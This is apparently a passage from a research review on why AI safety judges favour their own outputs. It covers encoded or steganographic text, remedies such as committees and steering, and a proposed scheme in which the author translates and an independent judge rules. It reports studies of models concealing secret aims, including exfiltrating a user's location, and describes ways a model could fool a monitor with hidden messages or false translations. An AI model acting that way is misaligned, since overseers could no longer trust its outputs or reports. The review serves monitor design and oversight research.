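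The extra effect in encoded text is the hardest to interpret, partly because it depends on the scale. The subtraction assumes that encoding adds the same number of points to both miss rates. Suppose instead that the judge can't read a certain share of encoded texts, passes all of those, and judges the rest as it would judge plain text:

miss rate on encoded text = unreadable share + (1 − unreadable share) × miss rate on plain text

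The unreadable share must be about 28% to produce the 35% miss rate on the other model's encoded texts. With that share, the judge should miss about 38% of its own encoded texts, so the observed 43% includes an extra effect of 5 points. The regression works with odds and gives a third answer. Encoding multiplies the odds of missing the other model's texts by 4.8, and the same increase would raise the miss rate on the judge's own texts from 14% to 44%, which leaves no extra self-preference. The reading test can help here because it directly estimates how much the judge can't read.

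Even if the extra effect were real, it might come from the shared standards described earlier. The model may apply a looser standard to encoded text both when it writes and when it judges. The control proposed earlier would also help here, provided the judge answers each request in the same code.

The experiment would also need many harmful texts. Assuming independent verdicts and the usual 5% threshold, these are the approximate numbers needed in each of the four cells for an 80% chance of detecting each effect:

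| Effect | Size in the example | Harmful texts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Reading failure | 25 points | 40 |
| Self-preference in plain text | 4 points | 1,000 |
| Extra self-preference in encoded text | 4 points | 3,300 |

Judging each text in both forms should lower the last number, but existing collections are still far too small. Four generators produced 2,152 answers to C-SafeQA questions that asked for encoded output, and 187 of those answers were labelled unsafe. An average of 47 unsafe answers per generator is enough to detect a large failure to read encoded text, but not a self-preference of a few points.

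## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce self-preference by changing what the judge sees, the question it answers, the choice of judge, or the model itself. Most trials used reading comprehension, code, summaries or everyday requests. Researchers tested only two remedies on harmful actions: judging in a fresh context, and training models to report on themselves.

### Changing what the judge sees

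Grading in a fresh context is the remedy that takes the least computation, little more than is needed to read the text again. It avoids the leniency that *Self-Attribution Bias* found towards insecure code and risky actions in the judge's own turn, but it doesn't remove a preference that comes from the wording. The judge may also lose information it needs, though quoting the user's request in the new prompt restores some of it.

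The two-word synonym swap that Mahbub and Feng tested, described earlier, addresses the wording. A separate model chooses the words, which adds one model call per answer. These are the results for four of their judges on reading-comprehension questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct:

| Judge | Rejected its own wrong answer, original wording | Rejected its own wrong answer, after the swap | Change in overall accuracy |
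|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 points |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 points |

The swap helped all four judges, but three of them still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. It can also make a judge stop preferring its own answer when that answer is right. Overall accuracy fell for three of the nine judges in the study. The largest fall, 2.8 points, was for DeepSeek-V3, which had been especially likely to prefer its own wrong answers. For that judge, the swap changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

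The researchers edited only the judge's own answers, so anyone using the method has to know which answers the judge wrote. They left testing edits to both answers for later work.

The researchers also had another model restyle the judges' code without changing its output. Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct programs over its own faulty ones 55% of the time, up from 23%, though the percentages suggest there were only about 22 cases. It recognised its own code about 14% of the time both before and after the restyling, so something other than weaker recognition must have caused the gain.

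As described earlier, disguising the text more heavily, by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, increased the bias. Mahbub and Feng conclude that removing self-preference completely would require separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which they consider impossible. A safety judge's standard of harm plays the same role as those beliefs, and rewording a text does not change it.

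### Changing the question

Yang and colleagues, who built the equal-quality pairs, tested having the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The overall winner is the answer picked on at least three of the five. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than five specific choices. Developers only have to change the prompt, but each comparison takes more computation.

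The trial covered the four judges with the strongest self-preference, and the method reduced it by 31.5% on average. Much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 percentage points to about 9. The average reduction for the other three was therefore only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. They didn't try the method on judges that underrate their own outputs, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

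Some of the reduction could come from less consistent judging, because a choice counts only if the judge makes it in both presentation orders. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in both orders 60% of the time, against a baseline of 40%. If the new format made a third of the choices behind each rate depend on the order, the rates would fall to 40% and 27%. The measured bias would drop from 20 points to 13, even though the judge was no fairer. Yang and colleagues report that the judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. That is reassuring, but those pairs are much easier to judge than the near-equal ones.

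Splitting up the question doesn't always help. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference on writing instructions when judges checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. The two findings may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers, while Pombal and colleagues had them assess one at a time, as most safety judges do.

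Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference by dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most. This suits a benchmark with many criteria, but it is harder to apply to a safety filter because the disputed cases still have to be judged.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict had mixed results in the experiments described earlier, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raised self-preference slightly. Pombal and colleagues varied the models' reasoning effort on writing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overestimation ratio rose, but nearly all of the rise had appeared at low effort, where the ratio was 1.56. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71, 1.48 and 1.60 at low, medium and high effort, with intervals too wide to show a trend.

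Reasoning may still be useful for a safety judge despite the higher ratio. It also halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, so the model may have passed fewer of its own failures. On insecure code, however, longer reasoning had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias.

### Changing the judge

A committee gives each judge one vote, so one model's favouritism decides the result only when the others are nearly evenly split. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from the largest model in each of their five families. The next table shows the overestimation ratio for each model's code when the model judged it alone and when the committee judged it.

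| Author of the code | Author judging alone | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first four changes were statistically significant. None of the five changes on writing instructions was, although GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10. Pombal and colleagues conclude that committees reduce self-preference but do not eliminate it.

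The committee's ratios can't be read in the same way as a single judge's, because GPT-5 has only one vote in five. The committee can pass GPT-5's failing code only if at least two other models also vote to pass it. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore probably comes more from faults that are hard to spot, or from errors the models share, than from GPT-5's favouritism. Gemma's ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.41, but this is hardly a reduction in bias, since Gemma had almost none to begin with. The stronger members may find its failures easy to catch.

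The paper attributes the gains mainly to accurate members and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of families. However, the supporting analysis averages the members' individual ratios for 2,497 possible committees instead of using the committees' verdicts. These averages are higher when the members are more accurate, but they don't show which committees reduce self-preference best. Using five judges also means paying for five verdicts.

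A stricter option is to exclude any judge from the same model family as the generator. Awuni and colleagues found a same-family bonus of 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard. When they changed the make-up of their panel, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across families.

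*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) built this exclusion into a system in which models write test questions, answer them and grade one another. In one trial, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored answers to 120 questions on drug interactions, clinical reasoning and law. GPT-4o-mini was both a judge and a candidate, so the researchers could estimate its self-preference with a difference of differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was +0.04 for clinical reasoning and −0.04 for each of the other two subjects. Removing judges that shared a company with the candidate changed scores by at most 0.016 and did not change the rankings they rechecked.

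The paper says that its design rules out self-preference, but this holds only if the user excludes models from grading their own outputs. In this trial, GPT-4o-mini graded itself. The bias estimates are small, but they come from a single judge. Even a bias of 0.04 in one of three judges would shift the average by about 0.013, more than the 0.009 gap between the two best models in clinical reasoning. Exclusion takes little effort and could keep such a bias from changing the ranking when candidates are that close.

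### Different developers, similar mistakes

The main objection to relying on other developers' models is that they often make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this by comparing how often two models give the same answer with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

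For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 85% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 5%, so they agree on 90%. Unrelated models would both be right on 81% and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. The similarity is (90 − 81.3) ÷ (100 − 81.3), or about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option.

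The researchers divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A developer who builds a panel from the best available models may therefore be choosing those whose errors overlap most. The data are from early 2025 and cover multiple-choice questions, so the overlap could differ for current models or for judgments of harm.

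The paper's results on favouritism towards similar models are more encouraging, because larger judges generally showed less of it. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B. Stronger judges may share more mistakes with the models they grade but be less influenced by the similarity when scoring them.

In *CoEval*, three models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave identical verdicts on all 573 answers to a set of science questions. The verdicts' correlation with the answer key was 0.86 rather than 1, so all three must have been wrong together on some answers, unless the key was wrong. Adding a second or third judge from this group would have caught none of those errors, although Apartsin and Aperstein interpret the agreement as independent judges converging on the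 truth.

Giving more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel doesn't correct an error that most of them share. Apartsin and Aperstein found that this weighting works well when judges fail independently. Adding six judges that scored at random to a panel of four barely changed the weighted result. But when five judges shared one systematic error, they outnumbered the four good ones, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

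A judge from another developer is still useful because different models' errors overlap less than those of near-identical copies. How much it helps depends on the task, so a developer should measure this overlap on harmful texts with known labels.

### Changing the model

Steering changes a judge's behaviour without retraining it. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can add a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to push the model towards a certain behaviour. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, calculated one such vector from examples of fair and biased verdicts:

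steering vector = average activations for fair verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

They also used optimisation to find a vector that made the desired verdict more likely. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families supplied the reference labels by majority vote. The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method reversed when the prompt didn't say who wrote each summary, and it includes a fine-tuned version of the judge.

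| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Right votes for itself | Right votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering reversed nearly all the wrong votes but also many of the right ones. For example, a judge might make 100 comparisons, voting wrongly for its own output in 20, rightly for its own output in 40, and rightly for its rival's in the other 40. At these rates, the averaged vector would reduce its accuracy from 80% to 55%, the optimised vector would reduce it to 61%, and fine-tuning would raise it to 82%. The fine-tuning result may overstate the benefit, because the paper describes training on all the examples of these three kinds, which could include the test examples.

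The reference labels are also a problem. People who checked them agreed with 80% overall but with only 43.8% in the "wrong votes for itself" group, where they seem to have sided with the judge more often than with the panel. Many of the reversals the paper counts as successes may therefore have replaced a good verdict with a bad one.

Steering adds very little computation, but it requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually give to outside users. A prompt warning the judge about its bias didn't require this access, but it corrected none of the wrong votes.

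A different approach trains a model to report honestly on its own conduct, which targets concealment rather than favouritism. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were correct.

They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret aim, such as sending a user's location to an outside email address, and told it to keep the aim confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret aim. The trained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 and a false admission rate of 0% to 1%. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task.

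The training didn't make the model behave better, since the model pursued its secret aims about as successfully as before. By design, the training also lowered the model's accuracy on questions like those in the training set, because the model had to make mistakes to admit them.

The gains were smallest when the researchers asked whether the model's conduct had been harmful, which is the kind of question a safety judge has to answer. Li and colleagues note that some of the secret aims, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. They also suspect that earlier training makes models less likely to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe". A more basic limit is that the model's instructions stated its secret aim, whereas a model that fails to recognise harm in its own answer cannot report it.

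### What changes when the text is encoded

Several of these remedies are harder to use when the text is encoded. Swapping two words could destroy a message hidden in the letters of a text. A fresh context may remove the instructions that explain the code. Grading by dimension doesn't help a judge that can't read the text, although reasoning might help it work out the code.

If the author is the only member of a committee that can read the code, the other members will outvote it. Weighting judges by agreement would make this worse, since the one judge that could read the message would appear unreliable. Blocking a text whenever any member flags it would avoid the problem but raise more false alarms.

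A developer therefore has to choose between an independent judge that may not understand the text and an author that may be lenient. In the earlier comparison of monitors for encoded requests, a separate model caught only 46% of harmful requests in the hardest code. One way around the choice is to split the work, so that the author translates the text and an independent judge rules on the translation. None of the trials above tested this, so it is only a proposal. It could work as follows:

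1. In a fresh context, the author receives the encoded text and any instructions about the code, and writes out the full meaning without rating it.
2. Where possible, a program checks the translation against the encoded text.
3. An independent judge receives the translation, the user's request and a written policy, and decides whether the answer is harmful.
4. The system blocks the answer if the translation is missing, fails the check or contains harm.

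The author would no longer decide what counts as harmful, so a loose standard would matter only if it affected the translation. Li and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, because their model disclosed what it had been told to do more reliably than it called its conduct harmful. But they had trained that model to make admissions, and an ordinary model might disclose less.

The whole scheme depends on faithful translation. Let f be the share of harmful texts that the author translates faithfully, and m the independent judge's miss rate on those translations. If every unfaithful translation gets through, then:

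overall miss rate = 1 − f × (1 − m)

If the judge misses 10% of harmful texts in plain language and the author translates 95% of them faithfully, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. If the author translates only 80% faithfully, the rate is 28%. In the invented example from the previous section, the author missed 43% of its own encoded texts when it judged them directly. Having the author translate and the judge grade would miss fewer, as long as the author translated more than about 63% of the texts faithfully.

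The model that wrote a text may mistranslate it without intending to deceive. It may be unable to read its own code in a new conversation. It may translate the text's surface meaning and miss the hidden message, or its safety training may lead it to soften the details that make an answer dangerous. It may also refuse to write out harmful material. Treating a refusal as a warning would be safer than letting the answer through, though it would block some harmless texts on sensitive subjects. A model that was deliberately hiding something could invent a harmless translation, and an independent judge that couldn't read the original would be unable to tell that the translation was false.

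Some codes allow a strong check. If a simple, reversible cipher produced the text, a program can re-encode the translation and compare the result with the original. For a message hidden in letters, the author could state the rule, such as taking the first letter of each line, and a program could apply it. The author then couldn't alter the message directly, but it could still give a false rule that produces an innocent one. If the developer already knows the code, a program can decode the text without the author. The hardest cases are codes without fixed rules, such as private euphemisms. A second translation by the same model would be a weak check on these, because both versions could leave out the same thing.

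A trial could compare four arrangements on the same harmful and harmless answers:

| Who reads the code | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|
| Author | Author |
| Independent judge | Independent judge |
| Author, by translating | Independent judge |
| A program, by decoding | Independent judge |

The difference between the last two would show how much harm goes undetected because of bad translations. Researchers could establish the true meaning of each text by having the model write its answer in plain language before encoding it. They should use the model's own answers rather than a fixed collection, since a model may translate other authors' harmful texts more faithfully than its own.
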